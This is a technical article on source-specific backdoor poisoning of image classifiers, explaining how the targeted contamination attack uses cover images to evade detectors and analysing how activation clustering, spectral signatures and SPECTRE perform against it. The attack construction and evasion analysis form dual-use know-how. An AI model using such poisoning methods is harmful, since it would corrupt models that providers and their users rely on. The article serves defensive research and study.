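# Source-specific backdoor poisoning and its detection by statistical contamination analysis

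## Backdoors, source classes and what detectors look at

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that makes it give an answer chosen by an attacker when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. In image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, attackers usually plant the rule by data poisoning, which means tampering with some of the training examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an attacker who adds a small red square to a small fraction of the training images and labels each of them "dog". A model trained on the altered dataset still recognises a horse in an ordinary picture, but classifies the same picture as a dog if someone adds the square.

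*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019; presented at USENIX Security in August 2021) describes a narrower kind of backdoor. In its example, a face-recognition system identifies a crooked system administrator as the CEO when the administrator presents the trigger, but still recognises everyone else correctly, even when they present the same trigger. If the trigger is a pair of oddly shaped sunglasses, the attacker adds photos of the administrator wearing them to the training data, labelled as the CEO. The attacker also adds cover images, which show other people in the glasses under their correct names, so that the model doesn't learn to identify every wearer as the CEO.

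In this example, the administrator is the source class, the true class of the inputs that the attacker wants misclassified, and the CEO is the target class, the label the attacker wants them to receive. A backdoor that works only on chosen source classes is source-specific. If anyone wearing the glasses were classified as the CEO, the backdoor would be source-agnostic. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, uses the same two terms. Other work, such as *DeBackdoor* (2025), uses One2One and All2One instead.

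The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that activate it. A source-specific backdoor requires two rates, because the attacker wants the trigger to work on images from the source class but not on those from other classes. Tang and colleagues report separately how many triggered images from the source class and from the other classes receive the target label.

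The formula A(x) = (1 − κ)·x + κ·δ adds a trigger to an image x, where δ is the trigger pattern and κ is a mask that sets how much of the pattern replaces the original at each pixel. Setting κ to 1 on a small patch and 0 elsewhere produces a sticker, while setting it to 0.2 over the whole image produces a faint overlay.

Most of the relevant experiments use two public datasets. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images of road signs in 43 classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of everyday objects in 10 classes. Images in both datasets are 32 by 32 pixels. Abad and colleagues count CIFAR-10 among the "toy" datasets that the field relies on too heavily.

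At a given poisoning rate, attack images (triggered, mislabelled images from the source class) make up a larger share of the target class, on average, when the dataset has more classes. In their comparisons of detectors, Tang and colleagues injected 800 attack images into GTSRB and 1,000 into CIFAR-10, about 2% of the training set in each case. An average GTSRB class has only about 912 images, so an average target class ends up 47% attack images. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images and ends up at 17%. This share, the attack fraction q, affects any detector that looks for a second population inside a class more than the overall poisoning rate does.

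### Representations, and four statistical terms

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Tang and colleagues write the classifier as F(x) = softmax(L(R(x))), where x is the image. R(x), the output of the penultimate layer, is the image's representation. The last layer, L, turns the representation into one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the network they built for GTSRB, the representation has 512 numbers, which L reduces to 43 scores.

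The last layer receives only R(x), so two images with the same representation get the same label. If the model classifies an attack image as the CEO, the image's representation must therefore lie in the region that L maps to "CEO". It doesn't have to lie among the representations of real photos of the CEO, though, and many detectors depend on a gap between the representations of attack images and those of real photos.

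Detectors describe such groups with standard statistics such as the mean and covariance. The mean of a class is the average of its representations, the centre of the cloud of points. The covariance is a square table that describes the cloud's shape. Its diagonal entries give the spread of each coordinate, and the rest give the degree to which two coordinates rise and fall together. For 512 coordinates, the table has 131,328 distinct entries. An average GTSRB class has 912 images from which to estimate them, so a detector that needs the covariance of one class alone is short of data.

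Principal components are the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out, in decreasing order of spread, each at right angles to those before it. Papers in this field often plot representations along the first two. Such a plot omits the other 510 directions, and two groups that overlap in the plot may still be well separated along one of those.

A Gaussian is the bell curve extended to many dimensions; its mean and covariance fix it completely. A Gaussian mixture is a pool of points from two or more such clouds. For a poisoned target class the obvious model is

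p(r) = (1 − q)·N(r; μ₁, S₁) + q·N(r; μ₂, S₂),

where N is the Gaussian density at the representation r, μ₁ and S₁ are the mean and covariance of the genuine images, μ₂ and S₂ are those of the attack images, and q is the attack fraction. The defender sees only the pool, without labels for the two groups, and has to infer from its shape whether one cloud or two produced it. That is easy when the means are far apart and hard when they are close. In one dimension, with equal shares and equal spread, the two humps merge into one as soon as the means come within two standard deviations of each other.

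### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, can do and knows, and what the defender has to work with. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the first three as headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In the threat model of Tang and colleagues, the attacker fully controls some of the sources that supply training data, but does not control the training itself, which a model provider carries out. The attacker does not see the finished model's parameters or the data from other sources, but knows the architecture, the optimisation algorithm and its settings, and may know which defence is in use.

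The defender sees all the training data and the finished model, including its representations, but does not interfere with training. The defender also has a clean reference set, a small collection of trusted, correctly labelled images. Tang and colleagues varied its size from 10% of the training set down to 1% to find how small it could be. On GTSRB, 1% is 392 images, or nine per class.

Other papers change these terms considerably. In *DeBackdoor*, the attacker trains the model and ships it as an executable with a few clean samples, and the defender can only feed it inputs and read the outputs. This rules out any method that needs representations or training data. In *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker only contributes data, while the defender runs the training, picks the architecture and holds 30 clean images per class, which on CIFAR-10 comes to 300 images, or 0.6% of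 the training set.

Abad and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume access to clean training data when models circulate through public repositories. This objection is stronger for someone who downloads a model from a stranger than for the defender in Tang and colleagues' setting, whose clean images come from the provider's own test data. Even in that setting, someone has to confirm that the labels are correct.

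### Three detection tasks and two error rates

Papers on "backdoor detection" address at least three different questions: whether a model is infected, which of its classes is the target, and which images are poisoned. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides defences in nearly the same way, into model-level, label-level and sample-level. A defender may look for poisoned images to remove them from a training set and retrain, or to screen inputs to a deployed model, which *TED++* (2025) compares to a firewall.

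These categories can overlap. Tang and colleagues' detector, SCAn, produces one decision per class when it runs offline on a whole dataset, and one per image when it runs online on incoming inputs. Mo and colleagues nevertheless classify it as a sample-level defence.

For any detection task, the usual scores are the true positive rate (TPR), the share of poisoned items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean items that it flags. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. Tang and colleagues fix the TPR at 95%, 99% or 99.5% and report the resulting FPR. Yang and colleagues report both rates at a preset threshold.

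The trouble is the word "items". The same FPR of 1% has quite different consequences depending on what the detector is judging:

| Task | Item | An FPR of 1% on GTSRB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model infected? | A whole model | The defender rejects one clean model in 100 |
| Which class is infected? | A class | About 35% of clean models have at least one class under suspicion, if the 43 verdicts are independent |
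| Which images are poisoned? | An image | The detector flags about 390 images in a clean training set |

Tang and colleagues print per-class and per-image FPRs in one table, under the headings "offline" and "online", and a reader could easily rank them against each other. Their per-class test on GTSRB covers 1,376 models with 43 classes each, or 59,168 decisions in all. Every model is infected, so the clean items are the 42 uninfected classes in each model. The resulting FPR measures how often a detector flags the wrong class when a backdoor is present, which does not directly show how often it would flag a clean model.

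Benchmarks for detecting whether a model is backdoored have to include clean models, which are hard to produce in large numbers because each one takes a complete training run. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) uses 210 clean models and 1,200 backdoored ones. With 210 clean models, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.48%, so the benchmark is too small to measure an FPR of 0.1%, which a test over tens of thousands of classes could measure.

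The share of flagged images that are really poisoned also depends on how many attack images the training set contains, so a defender can't work it out from the two rates alone. In a training set the size of GTSRB's with 2% attack images, a per-image detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% flags 745 attack images and 384 clean ones, so about a third of the flagged images are clean. If the attacker uses a tenth as many images, the same detector flags 74 attack images and 391 clean ones.

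Performance on one task can also affect performance on another. The detector that Yang and colleagues propose, also called SCR, first screens for suspicious classes and then picks out images only within those. Its mean per-image FPR is below 2% on each of three datasets. When they removed the screening step, the FPR rose to between 47% and 63%, while the TPR hardly changed. Nearly all of the method's precision on images therefore comes from identifying the right classes. Class errors can also lower the per-image results. When SCAn names the wrong class or none, Yang and colleagues report a dash instead of its per-image rates and count it as a TPR of zero in their averages.

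### The families of detectors

The detectors that recur in work on source-specific backdoors differ mainly in what they examine:

- Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search the representations within one class for a separate group or for outliers.
- STRIP and SentiNet blend or paste images together and record how the predicted labels respond.
- Neural Cleanse reconstructs, for each class, the smallest pattern that would push any image into it.
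- SCAn tests whether a class holds two populations, using what all the classes have in common.
- Beatrix compares higher-order statistics of a network's activations with those of clean images.
- SCR subtracts from each representation whatever clean images of the same class can account for, and examines the remainder.

None of these can work without some assumption about the trigger or the data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a trigger is just another feature of the images. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photo collection, without changing any labels, and the hats then worked as a trigger for "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to an image makes an ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the training set. A clean reference set would not expose the tennis ball as a trigger,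 because the trusted images contain the same association.

Each family of detectors fails against attacks that break its assumption. According to Tang and colleagues, the clustering methods, the blending and pasting tests and Neural Cleanse all assume that the representation of an image containing the trigger depends mostly on the trigger and very little on what else the image shows.

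## How targeted contamination works

These detectors assume that the trigger outweighs everything else in the image, which is known as trigger dominance. Tang and colleagues measured this dominance on GTSRB before they tried to remove it. They pasted a trigger onto about 200 road sign images from one source class (0.5% of the training set), labelled them as the target class and trained a network on the full set. They then added the trigger to images from every class. The network assigned 54.6% of these images to the target class, although the trigger had appeared on only one class in training. For images from the source class, the rate was 99.6%.

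With attack images from ten source classes, the overall figure rose to 95.8%. In the 2019 version of the results, these images' share of the training set also rises over the same ten steps, from 0.5% to 27.2%, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of the images' variety from that of their number. The step from six source classes to seven suggests that variety matters, because the share rose by only 0.6 percentage points while the overall figure rose from 87.1% to 94.4%. This evidence is weak, since each result is an average of only five runs.

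Tang and colleagues also tested the trigger without a road sign. They pasted it onto random pictures that belonged to no class, and they faded out everything in the attack images except the trigger. The network assigned at least 98.7% of these images to the target class, even when the attack images had all come from one class. It had apparently learned to assign the label from the trigger without using the features of road signs.

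The trigger determines the classification 98.7% of the time when no other features compete with it, but only 54.6% of the time when it appears on a real sign from another class. Its dominance is therefore a matter of degree, and a backdoor planted through a single class is already somewhat source-specific without any effort by the attacker.

The representations fit this account. In one test, the attack images came from classes 3 and 5, and the target was class 0. Along the first two principal components, triggered 3s, triggered 5s and genuine 0s form three separate groups in a clean network. In the infected network, the triggered 3s and 5s form one group, which remains separate from the genuine 0s. The penultimate layer has lost much of the information about which sign carried the trigger, but it clearly encodes the trigger's presence.

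### What the cover images change

The papers that introduced Neural Cleanse and STRIP had already mentioned triggers that work only on certain classes, but gave no details of how to plant one. The targeted contamination attack (TaCT) plants such a trigger by adding cover images to the attack images.

This works because the training data can fit more than one rule. If the attacker in the administrator and CEO example supplies only attack images, two rules fit every photo in the training set: "anyone in these glasses is the CEO" and "the administrator in these glasses is the CEO". The first is simpler, since a network can implement it by detecting the glasses and ignoring the face.

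Cover images do count against the first rule, because each shows a colleague wearing the glasses but is labelled with the colleague's own name. The second rule, which requires both the glasses and the administrator's face, classifies these images correctly, so training pushes the network towards it. The network can no longer discard information about the face once it has detected the glasses. The glasses also can't shift every representation strongly towards the CEO, because that would misclassify the colleagues.

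Tang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB with one source class. They held attack images at 2% of the training set and raised cover images from 0.1% to 1% (about 39 to 392 images). The share of triggered images from outside the source class that the network classified as the target class fell from 12.1% to 4.7%. The attack's success rate on the source class stayed between 96.3% and 98.0%, with no trend. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 96.0% and 96.9%, compared with 96.4% for a clean network, so a provider who checked only that accuracy would not notice the attack.

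Most of the benefit came from the first cover images. At 0.6% the misfire rate was already 4.8%, and the last 150 or so images made no real difference. The remaining 4.7% looks too high to be ordinary error, since the clean network gets only 3.6% of unaltered test images wrong, and those errors are spread over all the wrong labels. The comparison lacks a run with 2% attack images and no cover images. The nearest substitute is the 54.6% from the single-class experiment, which used a quarter as many attack images.

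The attack's success rate may not stay steady in other settings. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes a source-specific backdoor for face recognition, with one person as the source class and attack images that look correctly labelled to a human. As the number of cover images grew, the backdoor misfired less often on other people, but its success rate on the source person also gradually fell.

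*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) offers a likely reason. Triggered images that keep their correct label penalise the association between the trigger and the target, and can greatly reduce an attack's success. In that paper's attack, the relabelled and correctly labelled images come from the same pool, so the network receives conflicting labels for similar pictures. In TaCT, the two sets come from different classes, so a network that tells the classes apart can fit both. Road signs may be easier to tell apart than faces. An attacker can also reduce the conflict by varying the trigger's strength, for instance between attack and cover images, as in *CASSOCK* (2022).

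Tang and colleagues repeated TaCT with four triggers on four datasets, again with attack images at 2%. Besides GTSRB and CIFAR-10, they used ILSVRC2012, which has 1.28 million photos of objects in about 1,000 classes, and MegaFace, which has 4 million photos of 647,608 people. Their "box" trigger is a compact patch, their "watermark" is a dense, visible pattern, and their "normal" trigger is more scattered. The table shows the share of triggered source-class images that were classified as the target class.

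| Trigger | GTSRB | ILSVRC2012 | MegaFace | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Square | 98.4% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Watermark | 99.3% | 98.4% | 97.1% | 93.4% |
| Normal | 82.4% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 84.6% |

The choice of trigger affects success far more than the choice of dataset does. On CIFAR-10, the normal trigger was also conspicuous because it lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.9% to 81.2%. On the three other datasets, no trigger lowered ordinary accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

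### What the projection plots can show

Cover images also change where the representations of attack images lie. Tang and colleagues plotted the target class's representations in two infected networks along the first two principal components. The attack images and the genuine images form two separate groups without cover images, but "completely mingle together" when cover images are used. Tang and colleagues conclude that TaCT makes the representation of an attack image almost indistinguishable from that of a genuine one.

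The first plot is much better evidence than the second. Projecting onto principal components only discards coordinates, so any gap between two groups on the plot also exists in the full space. Groups that overlap on the plot may still be separate in the full space.

A gap can easily fall among the 510 directions that the plot omits, because principal components follow total spread, whether or not that spread separates the groups. Suppose that the attack images and the genuine images have the same covariance S, and that their means differ by the vector Δ. The covariance of the whole target class is then

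S + q(1 − q)·ΔΔᵀ,

where q is the attack fraction. The gap between the groups adds q(1 − q)·|Δ|² to the variance along its own direction. It shows up on the plot only if that addition lifts the direction into the top two.

For example, a class might have variances of 25 and 16 along its two widest directions, with the gap between its two groups along a third, where each group has a variance of 1. If the groups' means are 6 apart and the attack fraction q is 0.47, the gap adds about 9 to the variance along the third direction, for a total of 10. That is less than 16, so the plot leaves this direction out and the groups overlap completely in the plot. Yet the means are six standard deviations apart along the missing direction, and if both groups are Gaussian, a cut halfway between the means would misplace about one image in 700. The means would have to be 7.8 apart for the plot to include this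 direction, or 10.3 apart if q were 0.17, so a smaller attack fraction makes the same gap harder to see.

The separation in this example is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance between two means in units of the spread within the groups. In general it is

D = √(ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ),

where S⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance, gives more weight to directions in which the groups are narrow. Tang and colleagues print such a distance above each plot in an appendix that shows TaCT with triggers of several sizes and positions. When D is computed over all the coordinates, it is a much better guide than the plot to whether a detector could separate the groups.

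If attack images and genuine images had exactly the same distribution of representations, no test on those representations could find the attack, including SCAn, the paper's own detector. The abstract's milder phrase, "less distinguishable", is therefore the safer reading. How much less distinguishable the attack images are depends on what a detector can find in more than two dimensions.

### How much of the target class is poisoned

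If a target class holds n genuine images and the attacker adds a attack images, the attack fraction is

q = a / (a + n).

Cover images don't enter into it, because they keep their own labels and end up in other classes.

When all K classes are the same size and the attack images amount to a share p of the clean training set, the formula becomes q = pK / (1 + pK). With p at about 2%, it gives the shares already quoted for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and far higher ones for the two larger datasets:

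| Dataset | Genuine images in an average class | Attack images | q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.17 |
| GTSRB | 912 | 800 | 0.47 |
| ILSVRC2012 | 1,280 | about 25,600 | 0.95 |
| MegaFace | 6 | about 80,400 | above 0.999 |

The GTSRB value is 0.46 for exactly 2% and 0.47 for 800 images, a negligible difference. The size of the target class has a larger effect. A GTSRB target half the average size would have a q of 0.64, and one twice the average size would have a q of 0.30. The attack fraction also differs between the GTSRB experiments. The 200 images used to demonstrate trigger dominance give a q of only about 0.18 in an average class.

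In the last two rows of the table, the attack images can't all be distinct images from one source class. An average ILSVRC2012 class has 1,280 images, so 25,600 attack images would use up 20 whole classes. MegaFace has an average of six photos per person, far fewer than the roughly 80,400 attack images. Tang and colleagues do not explain how the attack reached 2% on these datasets. They may have drawn on many source classes, used the same images repeatedly, or calculated the 2% relative to something other than the full training set.

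These possibilities would produce different attacks. With 20 or more source classes, the backdoor would be less specific than the one on GTSRB. Repeated copies of a few images would form an unusually tight group among the representations, which could make a second population easier to detect. If the 2% figure is literal, genuine images would make up only about one in 21 of the images labelled as the target on ILSVRC2012, and the attack images would be the class's main population. This would hardly change ordinary accuracy, since one class in 1,000 contributes only a tenth of a percentage point to the total. GTSRB and CIFAR-10 avoid this problem because an average class in either dataset is large enough to supply all the attack images.

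## How activation clustering and spectral signatures fare

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both analyze one class at a time and need no clean reference set. If TaCT made attack images indistinguishable from genuine ones, both methods would fail. Published tests have given conflicting results on whether they do.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), the defender runs every training image through a network trained on the untrusted data, records the representations and sorts them by class. The defender then reduces each representation to ten numbers using independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Six or fourteen numbers worked about equally well.

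The 2-means algorithm divides each class into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to tell a real division from an arbitrary one.

The silhouette score is one way to do this. For each point it is

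s = (d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂),

where d₁ is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and d₂ is its average distance to the other cluster. The average of s over a class is close to 1 if the clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if the boundary cuts through a single cloud. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, and treat the smaller cluster in any class above it as poison.

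Even in Chen and colleagues' own tests, the margin between poisoned and clean classes was thin. Ten poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and the same classes without poison scored between 0.07 and 0.11. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison. Chen and colleagues preferred a slower test, exclusionary reclassification, in which the defender retrains the network without the suspicious cluster and then uses it to classify the removed images. The retrained network mostly assigns genuine images their given label and attack images their source class.

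When 10% of each class in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was poisoned, clustering the activations sorted images into clean and poisoned with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

Tang and colleagues count activation clustering among the methods that depend on trigger dominance, but Chen and colleagues expected it to work for a different reason. They argued that the network responds to features of the source class as well as to the trigger, so attack images should stay near their source class and away from genuine images of the target. Their MNIST attack fits this account. A single trigger turned 0s into 1s, 1s into 2s and so on, apparently all within one training set, so the trigger alone did not determine the label. By this reasoning, a source-specific backdoor might be easier to find, since the network has to use features of the source class.

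### The silhouette score under TaCT

Tang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They reimplemented activation clustering with ten independent components and used the silhouette score to decide which class was infected. Against source-agnostic backdoors, it made no false alarms on either dataset, even at a TPR of 99.5%. Against TaCT, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the target classes on GTSRB also flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, or about 33 of the 42 in each model. At the same TPR on CIFAR-10, the FPR was 21.1%, or about two of the nine clean classes in each model. At a TPR of 99%, the FPR rose to 90.6% on GTSRB and 47.8% on CIFAR-10.

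The GTSRB result is not much better than guessing, since flagging classes at random would give an FPR of 95% at a TPR of 95%. The CIFAR-10 result is considerably better, so some trace of the second group evidently remains there, though not enough for a usable detector.

Both figures are rates for classes, and they depend on how the target class compares with the clean ones. A clean class with natural subgroups can have a high silhouette score, which raises the FPR even if 2-means has perfectly separated the attack images in the target class. The results therefore show that the silhouette score often fails to identify the infected class, but they don't measure how many attack images ended up in a cluster of their own.

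Tang and colleagues report no results for exclusionary reclassification, the test that Chen and colleagues trusted most. It could plausibly work against TaCT if the clustering succeeded, because the new network would learn to ignore the trigger from the cover images that remain in the training set. Chen and colleagues also describe a simpler test, which compares the sizes of the two clusters and assumes that clean classes tend to split about evenly. This test would not help on GTSRB, where the attack fraction is 0.47, because even a perfect clustering would produce a 53/47 split and the infected class would look clean.

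### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, dispense with clusters. For each class, the defender subtracts the mean representation R̄ from every representation and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector of this matrix, v, is the class's first principal component. Each image then gets an outlier score,

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)²,

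the square of its distance from the class mean along v. The defender sets an upper bound on the number of attack images, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class, and retrains the network.

Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 attack images from a single source class and no cover images. In their main experiments, the removal step left at most 57 attack images, and often none.

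The method depends on v pointing from the genuine images towards the attack images. As in the projection plots, the gap Δ between their means adds q(1 − q)·|Δ|² to the variance along Δ. v points along Δ when this addition makes the variance there larger than in any direction of ordinary variation, such as lighting or viewing angle. Otherwise v points along a direction of ordinary variation, and the defender removes unusual genuine images.

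In the earlier example, with variances of 25 and 16 along the two widest directions, a gap of 6 was enough to separate the groups almost perfectly, but it is far too small for spectral signatures. For v to turn towards the gap, the gap would have to reach 9.8 at an attack fraction of 0.47, 13 at 0.17 and about 29 at 0.03.

Tran and colleagues give examples of success from real networks. They list the largest singular values of the "cat" class before and after they added triggered cars. The values were 1,017, 892 and 878 for the clean class, and 1,884, 1,031 and 914 for the poisoned class. The poison created a new top direction, and the clean class's two largest values reappear almost unchanged below it. Adding triggered planes to the "bird" class had the same effect with a smaller margin, 1,613 against 1,207.

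They also say the method should work when |Δ|² is at least 6σ²/q, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. They acknowledge that the constant is somewhat arbitrary, but the dependence on q matters. To meet the condition, the means must be 6σ apart at an attack fraction of 0.17 and 14σ apart at 0.03.

A very large attack fraction causes a different problem, because the scores measure distance from the mean of the pooled class. That mean lies a distance q·|Δ| from the genuine images and (1 − q)·|Δ| from the attack images. At 0.47 these distances are nearly equal, and squaring discards the sign that would tell the two groups apart, so the scores would barely distinguish them even if v pointed exactly along the gap. The removal quota would be 1,200 of the 1,712 images in an average GTSRB target class, so the defender would lose many genuine images whatever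 the scores were. The guarantee also provides almost no assurance here, because its definition of separability tolerates an error rate of up to q in each group.

### The result that was left out

Tang and colleagues describe spectral signatures as a special version of activation clustering that uses the first two principal components. They conclude that it fails against TaCT for the same reason as activation clustering, and omit the result for lack of space. This description is inaccurate. Spectral signatures uses one direction and no clusters, and it does not test whether a class is infected, so a poor silhouette score is little evidence that it fails. It may well have failed on their GTSRB models, but an attack fraction of 0.47 would also make a conventional attack, without cover images, hard for it to detect.

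Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) did publish numbers in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. They trained ResNet18 networks, a standard design for image classification, and scored each detector on individual images, averaging over three runs. The table compares TaCT with BadNets and Trojan, two conventional attacks whose triggers work on images from any class.

| Detector | Attack | CIFAR-10: TPR / FPR | GTSRB: TPR / FPR |
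| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation clustering | BadNets | 100% / 2.5% | 97.0% / 7.1% |
| Activation clustering | Trojan | 0% / 3.5% | 98.7% / 5.8% |
| Activation clustering | TaCT | 0% / 4.5% | 99.5% / 9.6% |
| Spectral signatures | BadNets | 100% / 4.2% | 98.0% / 38.3% |
| Spectral signatures | Trojan | 18.0% / 4.5% | 97.9% / 38.3% |
| Spectral signatures | TaCT | 25.3% / 4.4% | 98.7% / 25.3% |

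On GTSRB, both detectors find nearly all the TaCT images. On CIFAR-10, both do badly against TaCT, but just as badly against Trojan, which is not source-specific. The 25.3% for spectral signatures is unstable, with a standard deviation of 28.3 percentage points across the three runs. In these experiments, the dataset affects detection much more than whether the backdoor is confined to a source class.

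The number of attack images probably explains much of this. Spectral signatures removes the same number of images from every class, so that quota can be calculated from its error rates. On CIFAR-10 under TaCT, an FPR of 4.4% and the removal of a quarter of the attack images imply about 223 removals per class. If the quota is 1.5 times the number of attack images, Qi and colleagues seem to have used about 150, for an attack fraction of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for Tang and colleagues. The same arithmetic on GTSRB gives at least 156 attack images, or a fraction of 0.15 or more in an average class.

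When 3% of a class is poisoned, the poisoned and clean groups must be very far apart for either detector to find the poison. The 2-means algorithm splits points into two clusters to reduce their total squared distance from the cluster centres. Cutting a single Gaussian cloud in half removes 64% of the variance along the direction of the cut. If all ten components have the same variance, as ICA normally leaves them, isolating a group that makes up 3% of the class reduces the total more than such a cut only when the group's mean is nearly eight standard deviations away. At 15%, fewer than four are enough.

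This doesn't explain why Tang and colleagues found clustering harder on GTSRB. Their networks were much smaller than ResNet18, which may be part of the reason, since Qi and colleagues show for another attack that the choice of network can change how far poisoned and clean representations separate. The difference between judging classes and judging images may account for the rest. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

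High detection rates on GTSRB also come with many false positives. With an FPR of 25.3%, spectral signatures discards a quarter of the clean training images, mostly from classes that contain no attack images. On unpoisoned data, it still flagged 15.0% of CIFAR-10 and 39.1% of GTSRB.

### Rescaling before the search

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, tackle the problem of wide ordinary variation by whitening the representations. Whitening stretches and shrinks the space until the genuine images have the same variance in every direction. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the genuine images' mean and covariance, it replaces a representation h with

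h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)·(h − μ̂).

In the new coordinates, the distance between the two means is the Mahalanobis distance D, which adds q(1 − q)·D² to the variance along the line between them. That variance would otherwise be 1. The example class with variances of 25, 16 and 10 now has variances of 1, 1 and 10, so the top direction is the one that separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

But the defender doesn't know which images are genuine. A covariance computed from the whole class would include the gap's contribution, and whitening with it would shrink the 10 to 1 along with everything else. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which is meant to recover the covariance of the main population even if a minority of the points are contaminated.

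The number of images that robust estimation requires grows with the square of the number of coordinates. The representations that Hayase and colleagues used had 4,096 coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 clean images, so they first reduce the class to its top k principal components. A small k may discard the direction that separates the poison, while a large k ruins the covariance estimate. In one of their tests, k = 60 was large enough to make the method fail completely, so they choose k with a separate algorithm.

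The final score combines several directions, because an attacker can spread the poison over more than one, for example by using different trigger pixels in different attack images. Each image gets

τᵢ = h̃ᵢᵀQh̃ᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)),

where Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened class, I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, the score treats all directions alike. As α grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction that spectral signatures uses. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In a test with 250 attack images and two trigger pixels, 30 attack images survived at this setting, compared with 69 at α = 0 and 97 when only the top direction counted.

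They also found that the plain spectral method failed on CIFAR-10 when the target class held between 64 and 256 attack images. It removed so many genuine images instead of attack images that the backdoor worked better than with no defence. SPECTRE eliminated the backdoor throughout this range, which includes the estimated 150 attack images in Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

Hayase and colleagues did not test SPECTRE on TaCT, but two later papers did. In Qi and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found all of the attack images and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the clean ones. Clustering had found none of the attack images, and spectral signatures had found a quarter. SPECTRE's success is strong evidence that the attack images were separable and that the other two methods used the wrong directions in feature space. On GTSRB, however, SPECTRE found no attack images in any of the three runs and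 wrongly flagged 5.5% of the clean ones. SPECTRE first picks one class as the target and then removes images only from that class, so finding no attack images at all suggests that it picked the wrong class.

Yang and colleagues removed that possibility by telling SPECTRE which class was the target and how many attack images it contained. They averaged ten runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The last two datasets have 500 training images per class.

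| Dataset | Attack images | Attack fraction | TPR | FPR | Approximate separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 91.8% | 0.17% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 0.33 | 85.2% | 0.07% | 2.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.29 | 89.0% | 0.02% | 2.9 |

The tiny FPRs are less impressive than they look. In each row, the number of clean images flagged equals the number of attack images missed. This happens when a detector is set to flag exactly as many images as there are attack images. All the false alarms fall in the target class, but the FPR divides them by the clean images in every class. The 37 false alarms on CIFAR-100 are 7% of the target class's genuine images.

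The fair baseline for SPECTRE is a defender who has the same information but picks images from the target class at random. That defender's TPR would equal the attack fraction, between 17% and 33%. SPECTRE does far better, which is possible only because the two groups differ.

The last column of the table uses the observed errors to estimate the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, assuming the scores follow two equally wide bell curves. SPECTRE's scores don't have exactly this shape, and reducing the representations to k components may have discarded part of the gap, so the figures are only a rough guide. They are well below the 6 of the worked example, and two groups 2.5 standard deviations apart overlap noticeably. Tang and colleagues are therefore right that attack images are hard to tell from genuine ones under TaCT, but "indistinguishable" is true only of the two-dimensional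 plot.

Without those hints, the defender has to find the target class and estimate the spread of its genuine images, even though the class may be heavily contaminated. At an attack fraction of 0.47, genuine images barely form the majority that a robust estimator needs. The defender could instead estimate the spread from clean images in other classes, provided that genuine images vary in much the same way in every class.

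## How input-perturbation tests and trigger inversion fare

STRIP, SentiNet and Neural Cleanse feed altered images to the trained network and record its predictions. A defender can therefore use them with only the model and some clean images, without the training set. Because they do not examine representations, it doesn't matter whether the representations of attack images lie near those of genuine ones. But all three look for a trigger that works on many different images, and a source-specific trigger works on few.

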